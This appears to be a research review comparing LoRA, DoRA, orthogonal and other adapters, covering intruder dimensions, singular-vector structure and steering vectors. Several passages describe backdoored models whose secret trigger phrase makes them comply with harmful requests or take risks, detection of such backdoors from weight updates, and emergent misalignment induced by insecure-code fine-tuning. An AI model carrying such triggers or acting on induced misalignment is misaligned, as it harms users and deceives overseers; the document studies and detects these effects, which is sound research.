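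Whether intruders appear also depends on settings that papers may mention only in passing. In a rank-64 adapter on Qwen2.5-7B, 1% of matrices had intruders with the standard scale and 66% with the rank-stabilized scale. Drake and Eberstadt used the rank-stabilized scale for their insecure-code adapters, but their learning rate was 20 times lower than Xie and Alanwar's, so it is hard to guess whether those adapters have intruders.

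Real adapters cross the threshold at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than the formula predicts. About half of this gap disappears when the calculation uses the measured overlap between the update's leading mode and the pretrained modes. Trained updates are evidently not randomly oriented relative to the pretrained weights, but they are close enough to random for the approximation to be useful.

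### Why does full fine-tuning stay below the threshold?

Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spreads its update thinly over many directions, whereas LoRA of rank r has to fit its whole update into at most r. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data and for the same number of steps as the LoRA runs. The updates covered roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The strongest part of the update outside the leading pretrained directions was typically 100 to 200 times below the threshold for an intruder, and at most 0.5% of matrices had one.

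They built five artificial updates of equal total size to separate the effects of concentration and position, then added them to about 24 Qwen matrices, again scaling each update up and down.

| Strength | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One mode | Random | Intruder in every matrix, at the predicted strength |
| Spread out | Random | Intruders, but only at three times that strength |
| One mode | Along leading pretrained directions | No intruder at any strength |
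| Spread out | Along leading pretrained directions | No intruder at any strength |
| One mode | Along weaker pretrained directions | A new leading singular value, but no intruder |

An intruder therefore needs enough strength in one mode and a direction that is not already among the matrix's singular vectors. The last three rows also show that the cosine test would miss an adapter that greatly amplifies an existing pretrained direction, even if this has a large effect on behavior.

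But spreading can't be the whole reason full fine-tuning stays so far below the threshold. When an update is spread over 385 directions by this measure, its strongest mode must be at least 1/√385, or about a twentieth, of its total size. Concentrating the whole update in one mode would therefore raise the leading strength by a factor of 20 at most, leaving it about 10 times below the threshold instead of 200. The update from full fine-tuning must also be smaller overall, or lie mostly along the leading pretrained directions, which Xie and Alanwar's measurement leaves out.

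If a smaller update partly explains the difference, then low rank explains less of it, and a LoRA run with a lower learning rate should also have fewer intruders. Halving the Mistral adapter's learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0001 did reduce the share of matrices with intruders, from 91% to 27%, without lowering its math accuracy. Intruders are common in LoRA as people usually run it, but low rank doesn't make them inevitable.

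Full fine-tuning on narrow data can apparently also produce a concentrated update, even without a limit on its rank. *Behemoth* (2026) fully fine-tuned a small model, with matrices of rank 256, to change a single fact. Fewer than 40 directions captured 95% of the change to a layer's weights. Finding the same concentration after full fine-tuning on a behavior would be more informative than finding it under LoRA, because an adapter couldn't have caused it.

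### A direction can stand out because of the cap

Researchers who read a behavior direction from the weights often take the top singular vector of the weight update, ΔW. In an update of rank r, the component along that vector must account for at least 1/r of the update's squared Frobenius norm. That minimum is 100% at rank 1, about 6% at rank 16, and about 0.02% for a full-rank 4,096-by-4,096 update. A LoRA direction can therefore dominate its update, or even become one of the strongest directions in the whole weight matrix, just because the adapter's rank allowed few others. Its prominence is not evidence that the direction was important in the pretrained model, or that the model used it at all.

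LoRA updates are usually more concentrated than their rank limit requires. *BQ-LoRA* (2026) measured rank-16 adapters on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that their updates were spread over only about 8 of the 16 available directions. We can't tell from this measurement alone whether the cause is factorized training, which in theory should produce some concentration, or data that require only a few changes.

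A mode's prominence in the weight update does often indicate how much it matters to the fine-tuned behavior. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, split rank-64 LoRA updates into their 16 strongest modes and the rest. The strong modes alone produced most of the visible change in behavior, while the rest left the model close to its original behavior. When they combined the strong modes from one training run with the weak modes from another, the model behaved like the one from the run that supplied the strong modes.

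The strongest support comes from cases without a rank cap. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the top 20 singular vectors of the weight update ΔW from each matrix that writes to the residual stream, and flagged inputs with unusual activations along them. They tested this on models with a backdoor, a secret trigger phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests. In models they had fully fine-tuned, the method caught 93 to 100% of the attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. It did about as well on most of the LoRA models. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It found that most of the top singular vectors of the update related to the subject of the fine-tuning data under every adaptation method it tried. After training on pictures of flowers, for instance, they corresponded to concepts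 such as "alpine flowers".

These results make it unlikely that top singular vectors are just artifacts of the adapter. They show that the vectors reflect what fine-tuning added, such as a backdoor that the pretrained model did not have. They do not show whether a misalignment direction existed before fine-tuning. A useful control would be an adapter of the same rank and scale trained on harmless data, such as secure code. If its top singular vector stands out just as much, the prominence of the misaligned adapter's vector is weak evidence that the vector is specific to misalignment.

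The intruder studies don't answer the question for traits, because they didn't measure any. Shuttleworth et al. and Xie and Alanwar trained models on math, code, instructions and text classification, and measured spectra, forgetting and task accuracy. Drake and Eberstadt did study a trait, and found that LoRA's update on insecure code was concentrated on their misalignment direction at 3.7 times the chance level, but they didn't test for intruders. A fairly easy next test would be to shrink any intruders in a misaligned LoRA model and check whether misalignment falls along with forgetting.

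## Do DoRA, orthogonal and other adapters learn something different?

DoRA, orthogonal and other adapters change the weights in different ways, but no published study appears to extract a trait direction under DoRA and compare it with one from LoRA or full fine-tuning. The available evidence comes from the adapters' formulas, which limit the directions each can produce, and from experiments on math, code and images.

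### DoRA trains length and direction separately

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, split every weight vector into a length and a direction. If w₀ is a pretrained weight vector, DoRA replaces it with

w = m v/‖v‖, where v = w₀ + Δv

Here m is a trained number and Δv is the part of the LoRA product BA that updates this vector. Training starts with m = ‖w₀‖ and BA = 0, so the model begins unchanged.

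Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to w, and let v̂ be v scaled to length 1. The two parts then have these gradients:

- for the length m: g·v̂
- for the vector v: (m/‖v‖)(g − (g·v̂)v̂)

The second formula removes the part of g that lies along the current weight vector, then rescales the rest by m/‖v‖. For example, if v = (3, 4), m = 5 and g = (1, 0), the gradient for m is 0.6 and the gradient for v is (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to v.

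In a wide model, the projection removes very little of the gradient. A random gradient with 5,120 entries has only about 1.4% of its length along v. Liu and colleagues drop the projection in most of their experiments by treating ‖v‖ as a constant when computing gradients. This cut training memory on LLaMA-7B by about 24% and changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. The formula for w still divides v by its new length at every step, so growth in v along its own direction has no effect on the model.

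### Does the split have its own implicit bias?

DoRA takes its split of weights into magnitude and direction from weight normalization, an older technique for training networks from scratch. In *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization* (2019), Wu, Dobriban and colleagues studied that technique on linear regression problems where many solutions fit the data perfectly. Unlike plain gradient descent, weight normalization converges close to the solution with the smallest norm even when it starts far from zero.

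Suppose a model has two weights that start at (1, 1), and the data require only that the first become 2. Plain gradient descent ends at (2, 1). Weight normalization with infinitely small steps ends at about (2, 0.79), because lengthening and turning the weight vector also shrinks the second weight. If DoRA did this on a large scale, it would erode pretrained knowledge that the new data don't involve.

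But the effect is tiny for changes the size of a typical fine-tuning update. If the first weight has to move only from 1 to 1.01, the second shrinks by about 0.000025. The reason is visible in the combined effect of the two gradients. One small step with learning rate η changes w by

−η[(g·v̂)v̂ + (m/‖v‖)²(g − (g·v̂)v̂)]

When m = ‖v‖, as at the start of DoRA training, this is the ordinary gradient step, −ηg. The bias appears only as m/‖v‖ moves away from 1, and *Scaling DoRA* (Zelenin and Zhuravlyova, 2026) reports that this ratio stays close to 1 in practice.

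Other results on weight normalization depend on the set-up. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent for Weight Normalized Smooth Homogeneous Neural Nets* (2020) finds that weight normalization with exponential lengths probably tends toward sparse solutions. *Robust Implicit Regularization via Weight Normalization* (2023) notes that theories of sparse and low-rank bias require a tiny initialization, which real networks rarely have. Neither paper studies a short training run from pretrained weights.

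DoRA also keeps LoRA's product BA, and probably much of its implicit bias. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, show that BᵀB/η_B − AAᵀ/η_A stays constant under gradient flow for LoRA, and for DoRA with the simplified gradient, where η_B and η_A are the two factors' learning rates. DoRA therefore keeps the same imbalance between B and A that LoRA gets from starting B at zero. The result does not cover Adam.

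### The measurement that motivated DoRA

Liu and colleagues designed DoRA after comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning in VL-BART, a vision-language model trained on four image-text tasks. For each query matrix, they measured the average change in the lengths of its columns and the average change in their directions, at four points in training. Then they computed the correlation between the two across layers and training steps:

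- LoRA: +0.83
- DoRA: −0.31
- full fine-tuning: −0.62

Under LoRA, matrices whose columns changed more in length also changed more in direction, whereas under full fine-tuning they tended to change less in direction. Liu and colleagues conclude that LoRA cannot easily make a large change in one with only a small change in the other.

LoRA's positive correlation between changes in length and direction may simply reflect the size of its updates. A larger update usually changes both more, so the correlation would be positive if LoRA's updates varied a lot in size between layers or grew steadily during training. Liu and colleagues explain DoRA's negative correlation by comparing two updates of equal size, where the one that changes the vector's length more must turn it less. But that trade-off holds for small updates of equal size under any method. Comparing the methods at matched update sizes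 would show whether LoRA itself links length and direction. Even then, the correlation would not show which way the weights turned, which is what matters for a behavior direction.

### Columns, rows or the whole matrix?

As Liu and colleagues write the formula, each column of the weight matrix gets its own length. A column holds the weights for one input coordinate, so changing its length is the same as rescaling that coordinate. *BoRA* (2024) proposes training row lengths as well, because this formula doesn't give rows their own.

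In *MAP*, Si, Shi and colleagues (2025) object that nothing in matrix theory makes the column the right unit. They treat the whole matrix as one long vector and train only two lengths, one for the pretrained matrix and one for the update. With rank-32 adapters on LLaMA-7B, their method scored 78.8% on commonsense tests, and DoRA scored 78.4%. The gap was much larger at rank 4, 75.9% to 61.9%, but the DoRA scores came from earlier papers.

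Zelenin and Zhuravlyova describe DoRA's computation with row lengths instead, and this changes what the adapter can write. A row holds the weights for one output coordinate. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the ratios m/‖v‖, one for each row. The change in the layer's output is then

ΔWx = (D − I)W₀x + sDBAx

The second term is LoRA's push with its coordinates slightly rescaled. The first term rescales the pretrained layer's output, so it can point in a different direction for every input. With column lengths, the first term becomes W₀(D − I)x, which is the pretrained layer's output for a slightly rescaled input. In both versions, the update can have a rank far above r.

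A rank-1 DoRA adapter therefore does not have to push along a single line. Suppose the row ratios differ from 1 by about 1%, in no particular pattern. If the low-rank push is 5% as long as the pretrained output, the total push has a cosine of about 0.98 with the low-rank push. If the low-rank push is 1% as long, the cosine falls to 0.71, and reading b from the adapter could miss a substantial part of its effect. Wang and colleagues' test of whether the added vectors share a line would also be more informative for rank-1 DoRA than for rank-1 LoRA.

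### What other adapters can change

In the table, W₀ is the pretrained matrix, and B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting factors.

| Adapter | Fine-tuned layer | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| PiSSA | W₀ + s(BA − B₀A₀), with B₀A₀ built from the strongest modes of W₀ | Rank at most 2r |
| MiLoRA | The same formula, with the weakest modes | Rank at most 2r |
| Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) | W₀R, where R rotates blocks of input coordinates | Singular values stay fixed |
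| Householder adaptation (HRA) | W₀R, where R is a product of r reflections | Singular values stay fixed and rank is at most r |
| IA³ | Keys, values and MLP hidden units, each multiplied by a trained number | Only rescales existing coordinates |
| Bias-only training | W₀x + c | The same push c for every input |

PiSSA favors directions that the pretrained matrix already uses heavily. Both of its factors start at nonzero values, so the first step of gradient descent gives

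ΔW ≈ −ηs²(GA₀ᵀA₀ + B₀B₀ᵀG)

The first term keeps only the part of the gradient G that reads from the strongest pretrained input directions, and the second keeps only the part that writes to the strongest output directions. If a direction extracted from a PiSSA adapter overlaps with the leading pretrained directions, the initialization alone could explain the overlap. MiLoRA favors the weakest directions in the same way, but it learns more slowly at first because its factors are small.

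OFT rotates the layer's input, which changes the output by W₀(Rx − x), so it can push only along directions that the pretrained layer can already produce. W₀R has the same output singular vectors as W₀, so a search for output-side intruder dimensions would find none, whatever the adapter had learned. A rotation also preserves the length of x, so if W₀ has singular value σ along some output direction, OFT can change the output along it by at most 2σ‖x‖. OFT can therefore barely change the output along a direction where σ is small, while LoRA has no such limit. If OFT and LoRA gave the same behavior direction, the pretrained layer must already have been able to write along it. This test would be approximate in practice, because widely used OFT code only approximates a rotation.

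HRA ties the write vector to the read vector. A single reflection along a unit vector u gives

ΔWx = −2(u·x)W₀u

Rank-1 LoRA has independent read and write vectors, but here u determines both. HRA normally starts with pairs of identical reflections, which cancel and leave the model unchanged. Li, Yang and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the rank, HRA can produce an update exactly when a rank-r LoRA and a rotation of the inputs could each produce it.

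In an MLP, IA³ rescales the activations of existing hidden units. If hidden unit j has activation hⱼ and writes along dⱼ, multiplying hⱼ by lⱼ adds (lⱼ − 1)hⱼdⱼ to the residual stream. The total change is a weighted sum of write vectors from units that were already active, so IA³ can't make a layer respond to an input that activates none of its units.

Bias-only training has the opposite limits, and on a layer that writes to the stream it amounts to a trained steering vector.

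### Six methods with tuned learning rates

Adapters with different formulas can reach similar scores, so experiments often don't reveal these differences. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared LoRA, DoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA, OFT and HRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples each of math and code, with three random seeds and roughly equal numbers of trainable parameters. For every method and size, they tried five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 and chose one using held-out development data.

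Accuracy on grade-school math problems was nearly the same across methods. In Qwen, every average was between 82.6% and 83.9%. In Llama, the averages at the largest adapter size ranged from 70.3% for PiSSA to 72.0% for DoRA, and standard deviations across seeds were as high as 1.2 points. DoRA beat LoRA in all four coding comparisons but in only two of six math comparisons.

The methods differed more in how much the models forgot. Li, Lu and Liu measured forgetting as the increase in average loss per token on 200 Wikipedia articles. After Llama trained on code, the loss rose by 0.011 with LoRA, 0.014 with DoRA, 0.025 with OFT and 0.043 with PiSSA. PiSSA also had the best score on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, with 40.5% compared with 37.0% for LoRA. When all six methods used the same learning rate and adapter size, PiSSA caused the most forgetting in all 39 complete language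 comparisons.

The learning rate can matter as much as the method. For Qwen on math, tuning selected a learning rate of 0.001 for the smallest LoRA adapter and 0.00001 for the next size up. Their accuracy was almost identical (83.1% and 83.2%), but the smallest adapter caused about 12 times as much forgetting. Comparing a single tuned run of each method could therefore make LoRA look like either the most or the least disruptive adapter.

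An image experiment gave similar results. Li, Lu and Liu trained FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, an image generator, on 14 pictures of one cat, with four adapter sizes and eight learning rates. DoRA reproduced the cat better than LoRA on average at every size. LoRA changed the images for unrelated prompts least at three of the four sizes. Across the language and image experiments, LoRA had the lowest forgetting in nine of 12 settings, or in eight when they chose each learning rate on two seeds and measured forgetting on the third.

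In a larger test with 28 objects, LoRA changed images for unrelated prompts less than OFT did at all four sizes, but OFT better preserved the generator's accuracy at removing noise at three of the four.

### Does it matter whether singular values change?

One argument for OFT is that preserving the geometry of the pretrained weights, including their singular values, should protect what the model knows. LoRA also nearly preserves the singular values. To first order, an update ΔW changes the singular value σᵢ by uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ, so only 4,096 of the almost 17 million independent directions of change in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix affect its singular values. A random update would have about 1.6% of its length in those directions. On Llama, Li, Lu and Liu measured 3 to 4% for LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, and 11% for MiLoRA.

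They then tested whether these small changes mattered by restoring the pretrained singular values but keeping the fine-tuned singular vectors. At the largest adapter sizes, this changed the task score by less than one percentage point for every method, in both the language models and the image generator. When they did the reverse in the image generator, keeping the fine-tuned singular values but restoring the pretrained vectors, the score fell almost to that of the untrained model.

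So the useful part of the update was in how the singular vectors rotated. A researcher who checked only which singular values grew could easily miss a behavior direction in the weights.

### Where does the useful change sit?

Li, Lu and Liu also divided each matrix's modes into the strongest, middle and weakest thirds. They restored the pretrained vectors in one third at a time, using pretrained singular values throughout. The table shows the percentage-point change in math accuracy from restoring the strongest third at the largest adapter sizes.

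| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −1.0 | −27.4 |
| DoRA | −0.2 | −27.0 |
| PiSSA | −87.3 | −71.2 |
| MiLoRA | 0.0 | −5.8 |
| OFT | +1.0 | −19.0 |
| HRA | −77.6 | −11.1 |

PiSSA put its useful changes in the strongest modes in both models, as expected from its starting point. Restoring those modes also removed nearly all of PiSSA's forgetting, so the edit seems to have returned the model close to its pretrained state. Keeping only the changes to the strongest third of modes kept PiSSA's accuracy within one point in every language setting.

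LoRA and DoRA behaved almost identically within each model, but both behaved very differently between the two models. The pretrained model may be the reason, but tuning also chose higher learning rates for Llama than for the other model, ten times higher for LoRA and three times higher for DoRA. We would expect such a close match between the methods if DoRA's length correction made little difference.

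Restoring the strongest third reduced forgetting more, on average, than restoring either other third, for all six methods and in all three models. Forgetting therefore had a common location, even where the useful changes were in different places.

These results show that an adapter's formula can determine where the weights change. The resulting behavior direction in the residual stream may still be the same across adapters, because different weight changes can push activations the same way on the relevant inputs.

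### How reliable are published comparisons?

Most papers that introduce an adapter don't report enough to tell whether its advantage comes from its formula or from better tuning. Li, Lu and Liu reviewed the method papers behind a widely used adapter library and found 64 with a suitable comparison between trained methods. Only nine of these document training both methods repeatedly and give error bars that reflect the variation between runs. Seven document choosing each method's learning rate from at least three options using separate validation data. Twenty-five establish that the model, data, amount of training, adapted layers and number of trainable parameters were all comparable. No comparison meets every standard.

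These figures reflect what the papers documented, and most of the remaining papers are unclear about whether they took a given step. Li, Lu and Liu also used AI-assisted reviews, which they acknowledge can make the same errors.

The original evidence for DoRA comes from an uneven comparison. On LLaMA-7B, DoRA averaged 78.4% on eight commonsense tests and LoRA averaged 74.7%, but Liu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for DoRA and took the LoRA score from an earlier paper. When Li, Lu and Liu tuned both methods in the same way, they found a much less consistent advantage for DoRA.

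### Reinforcement learning

The gaps between adapters look much larger under reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for correct answers instead of example text. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on math problems with more than 12 methods. Average accuracy across six benchmarks was 40.5% before training, 42.5% with LoRA, 44.9% with full fine-tuning and 46.6% with DoRA. It fell to 22.3% with IA³, 18.0% with MiLoRA and 0.2% with PiSSA.

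Yin and colleagues argue that PiSSA collapsed because it focuses on the strongest components of the pretrained weights, while reinforcement learning tends to change the others. This does not readily explain why MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest components, also collapsed.

Every method used the same learning rate, 0.00001, so the ranking may partly reflect which methods suit that rate. But a poor learning rate can't easily explain the IA³ result. If the optimizer was a version of Adam, 1,024 steps at that rate could change each of IA³'s multipliers by only about 1%, which seems too little to cut accuracy almost in half. A problem in the training or evaluation code is at least as plausible an explanation.

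LoRA with a frozen random A scored 43.0%, slightly above ordinary LoRA, which fits Zhu and colleagues' results.

### Traits across adapter families

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of traits, and it measures behavior. The researchers fine-tuned four chat models on harmless conversations with LoRA, IA³ and two prompt-based methods, which train artificial tokens placed before the user's text. They tested 235 fine-tuned versions for unsafe answers and social bias. LoRA and IA³ generally did less damage than the prompt-based methods. The choice of model also made a large difference. Llama was fairly stable, Gemma lost the most safety, and Mistral varied the most. The same data can therefore affect a trait differently under different adapters, but this could happen even if every adapter pushed along the same direction by different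 amounts.

*LoRA-Patch* (2026) comes closer to the missing DoRA experiment by applying a steering-based backdoor defense to LoRA, DoRA and a third variant on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But a defense that works on several adapters does not show that they learned the same direction, since it can be fitted to each one separately.

Drake and Eberstadt used LoRA to train the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, which moved its activations 7.9 units along their misalignment direction, averaged over five seeds. Secure code moved them only 0.4 units. Repeating both runs with DoRA would directly test whether it moves the model along the same direction. An experimenter could then make two copies of the DoRA-trained model, one with only the low-rank change W₀ + sBA and the other with only the rescaled pretrained weights DW₀. If the first copy gave nearly all the misaligned answers, DoRA's separate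 lengths would have contributed little to the trait.

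## When a LoRA behaves like a steering vector, what has it found?

A LoRA adapter with room for many directions sometimes uses only one. The clearest example is the rank-64 adapter of Wang and colleagues, which added nearly parallel vectors at 40 tokens. That direction could be a concept the model already had, or it could be one of many directions that would have worked, selected by the adapter's form and random initialization.

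### The four tasks

Wang and colleagues were studying out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model uses something that its training examples imply but never state. They trained Gemma 3 12B on four tasks:

- **Risk:** the model always picks the risky option, or always the safe one, in invented choices. The test asks about its attitude to risk.
- **Risk backdoor:** the model picks the risky option only when a trigger phrase is present. The test asks whether it has a trigger.
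- **Locations:** the model learns distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities. The test asks which city it is.
- **Functions:** the model predicts the outputs of a function with a random six-letter name. The test asks for a description of the function.

A model that had only memorized its training answers would fail these tests.

### One direction at almost every token

The adapter was on the MLP down-projection of a single layer. Half of the 40 tokens came from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The comparison excluded the backdoor task. On every other task, nearly all pairs of added vectors had cosines close to 1 in absolute value.

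Because of the absolute value, opposite vectors also count as a match. The adapter therefore pushes along a single line, but the size and sign of the push could still depend on the input. An earlier report from the same group, *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, gives stronger evidence of a constant push. It used a rank-4 adapter trained on the risk task. The vectors this adapter added at about 90 tokens of a passage on poetry all had cosines close to 1, except at the first token.

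Wang and colleagues used a version of Adam and no weight decay, so implicit bias toward low rank is probably not the main reason the LoRA behaves like a steering vector. The data may explain it better, at least for the risk task. Its 288 questions have the same format and ask for a single letter, so the layer's inputs just before the answer probably share a large component, which makes the first gradient close to rank 1. If ordinary text also contains that component, the adapter will change the layer's output on unrelated text too, such as a passage about Trafalgar.

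### Using the vector alone

To test whether the single direction explains the adapter's effect, Wang and colleagues extracted it in two ways:

- take the first principal component of the added vectors at 20 tokens
- scale the 20 vectors to length 1 and average them

They scaled the resulting vector to match the adapter's average push along it, then used it to steer the original model. On the functions task, these vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and generalized less well. A fixed vector can thus reproduce much of what the adapter does, and the rest may depend on when the adapter pushes.

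Averaging can fail because the vectors an adapter adds cancel when they point in opposite directions. Standard PCA subtracts the mean first, so if the adapter added the same vector everywhere, the first component would contain only noise.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the test on other models, of 9 to 32 billion parameters, using rank-1 adapters on one layer. The table shows how often a model correctly described its own trained behavior. In the word game, the model tries to get another player to say a secret word.

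| Task | Rank-1 LoRA | Vector extracted by PCA | Vector trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Word game ("ring") | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Word game ("spring") | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

These tests are fairly easy for a fixed vector. Many of the questions, such as whether the model writes secure or insecure code, have one-word answers, so a constant push toward "insecure" would be enough to answer them.

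At rank 1, everything the adapter adds is a multiple of its write vector b, so PCA should return b, up to sign. The risk b should then have the same cosine, up to sign, with the code b as with the code PCA vector, but Bozoukov and colleagues report 0.02 for the first and −0.27 for the second. The PCA vectors apparently contain something besides the adapter's direct output, perhaps because the measurements came from a different layer.

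### Did the model already have the concept?

Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors from scratch, without a LoRA. On the three tasks without a backdoor, the vectors did at least as well as the adapters. A single vector has only a few thousand numbers and adds the same values for every example, so it has little capacity to memorize answers.

They hypothesize that the pretrained model already represents the concept and has circuits that use it. LoRA and direct training would then both find this representation, and the circuits would produce the generalization. The words closest to the extracted safety vector include "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese for "reduce", which fits this idea. But the words closest to the vector for Tokyo have no obvious connection to the city.

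If the hypothesis is right, a vector should work less well when the model has to learn something new. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found this in image and video generators by comparing steering vectors with a LoRA of the same size. When the goal was to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning, the LoRA had no detectable advantage in three models, and in a fourth it recovered 70% of the gain, compared with 112% for the vectors. But when supervised fine-tuning taught a generator what six fictional people look like, which it could not have learned in pretraining, the vectors recovered only 68 to 83% of the gain, and the LoRA recovered more.

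Language models show a similar pattern. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained one vector per layer to imitate a stronger teacher model. The vectors recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks when the teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning, but did much worse with other kinds of teacher. The emergent-misalignment datasets are used for supervised fine-tuning, so this success with reinforcement-learning teachers may not carry over to them.

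Sinii and colleagues make a related argument about math. If a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains, its success shows that the model already had the ability. The backdoor task is a reason to doubt that premise. Wang and colleagues added one fixed vector to the last token of every prompt, and the model took risks when the trigger was present and avoided them when it was absent, with accuracy near 100% on new examples of the same kind.

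A constant vector can make a behavior depend on a trigger by changing what the last token attends to. When Wang and colleagues restored the original attention queries at that token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. The pretrained model presumably had no concept linking this trigger to risk. The vector seems to have combined existing parts of the model in a new way, so a vector that works need not match a concept the model already had.

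### Different seeds, different vectors

Wang and colleagues trained five vectors for a single function, each with a different random seed, and the cosine similarities between them were low. If every run had found the same concept already in the model, the vectors should have pointed in similar directions.

They also compared the trained vectors with the average activation on the real name minus that on the codename, such as "London" minus "City 12345". Steering with this difference also works well in early layers, but its cosine similarity with the trained vector was very low. The trained vector for a function was no closer to that function's difference than to the differences for other functions.

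The agreement was better on the risk task. In *Mechanisms of Awareness*, the trained safety vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the one extracted from the LoRA. It was harder to interpret, though. The words closest to it included "titleImageUrl" and "JDBC" as well as the Chinese for "reduce".

Some of the disagreement could come from inert parts of the trained vectors. These runs started from a random vector of length 1 and used Adam, and both can leave an inert part. The part left by the random start differs between seeds, but it matters little if the trained vector ends up much longer than 1. Repeating the five runs from zero with plain gradient descent would show how much disagreement remains.

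Many directions may also work. Cai and colleagues trained sets of vectors one after another, forcing each set to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones at every layer. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set scored 67.5% on science questions, and the eighth scored 62.0%. *Mechanisms of Awareness* cites a more extreme case, in which more than 800 orthogonal vectors all make a model write code.

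### How both readings can hold

The vectors may share a small part, u, that changes the model's behavior, and differ only in parts that have no effect and are unrelated to one another. If the vectors have equal lengths and contain equal amounts of u, the cosine between any two is the fraction of their squared length that comes from u, so a cosine of 0.1 means u accounts for a tenth of the squared length. In that case, u could come from the model, and most of the rest from the random initialization and the optimizer.

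The more orthogonal vectors there are, the smaller the part they can all share. Their squared cosines with u add up to at most 1, so for eight vectors the average is at most 1/8. If all eight have the same cosine with u, it can be at most 0.35. For 800 vectors the limit is 0.035, which is not far above chance. With so little overlap, it seems more likely that the model has several separate routes to the same behavior.

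The best evidence that different steering vectors act through a shared part of the model comes from refusal. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, made refusal vectors by taking a mean difference, by training on next-word prediction and by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The cosine similarities between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. They then identified the connections between later components that carried each vector's effect. About a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the effect, and the sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more. The connections found with one vector also worked for the others, while a random set twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

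This overlap alone doesn't show that the vectors have a part in common, because two unrelated vectors that both make a model refuse might act through the same later connections. Cheng and colleagues got a more direct result when they set 85 to 96% of each vector's coordinates to zero. Each vector kept most of its effect, and the three methods agreed on some of the important coordinates.

Averaging the vectors is another test. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.2 because they share u, each has a cosine of 0.45 with u. The average of 16 such vectors would have a cosine of 0.89 with u, because the inert parts largely cancel. The average should therefore steer better than any single vector of the same length. If the vectors instead worked through separate mechanisms, the average would contain only a little of each.

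A moderate cosine doesn't guarantee an effect either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that vectors in Qwen-3.5 9B had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with each other, but none of them changed the model's behavior. In another comparison, a vector trained on one dataset worked on a second dataset without aligning with that dataset's own vector. But the two vectors came from different layers, which makes their cosine harder to interpret.

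### One layer or every layer?

On two of Wang and colleagues' tasks, functions and locations, the choice of layers seems to have determined whether the model generalized. LoRA on every layer had negligible test accuracy on both. An adapter on a single layer had high accuracy on functions when that layer was any of many early and middle layers, and some success on locations when it was in a narrow range of middle layers.

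The two set-ups differed in size as well as placement, so the comparison doesn't show that placement alone changed what the model learned. The all-layer version had adapters on three matrices per layer instead of one, and roughly 140 times as many trainable parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that the single-layer adapter did better because it avoided overfitting. A fairer test would spread the same number of parameters over all the down-projections.

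Training an adapter on a single early layer may also force a more general solution. The adapter can change what the codename means to the rest of the model, but later layers still compute the answer in their usual way. An all-layer adapter can learn the training answers directly.

Placement mattered much less on other tasks. On the risk task, a single-layer adapter at around layers 20 to 30 did as well as adapters on every layer. Bozoukov and colleagues' rank-1 adapters on insecure code scored 0.85 at the best single layer, compared with 0.82 for rank-32 adapters on every layer. On the word game, the all-layer adapters did better.

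How well a fixed vector can replace LoRA also depends on the layer. Cai and colleagues found that fixed vectors worked well in early and middle layers but poorly near the output, where LoRA still worked. Letting the vector's strength vary by token improved the results at all four late layers they tried, while a constant version with the same number of parameters did not. Late in the model, fewer layers remain to turn a constant vector into different effects for different inputs.

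Vectors trained at different layers can have similar effects at later layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that such vectors performed about equally well in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The average shifts they caused at the final layer had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.75, except for the shift from the last layer's vector, whose similarity to the others was about 0.21. But the shifts formed two clusters, and the paper concludes that different layers rely on different learned mechanisms.

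### Can one vector hold emergent misalignment?

A fixed vector reproduces emergent misalignment only partly. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, training a LoRA on a single layer with the insecure-code data is enough to cause the misalignment, most strongly at layers 21 and 41. Vectors averaged from single-layer adapters also make the original model misaligned. But they have to be scaled to 20 to 150 times their natural size, and the answers are less coherent than the adapter's at similar levels of misalignment.

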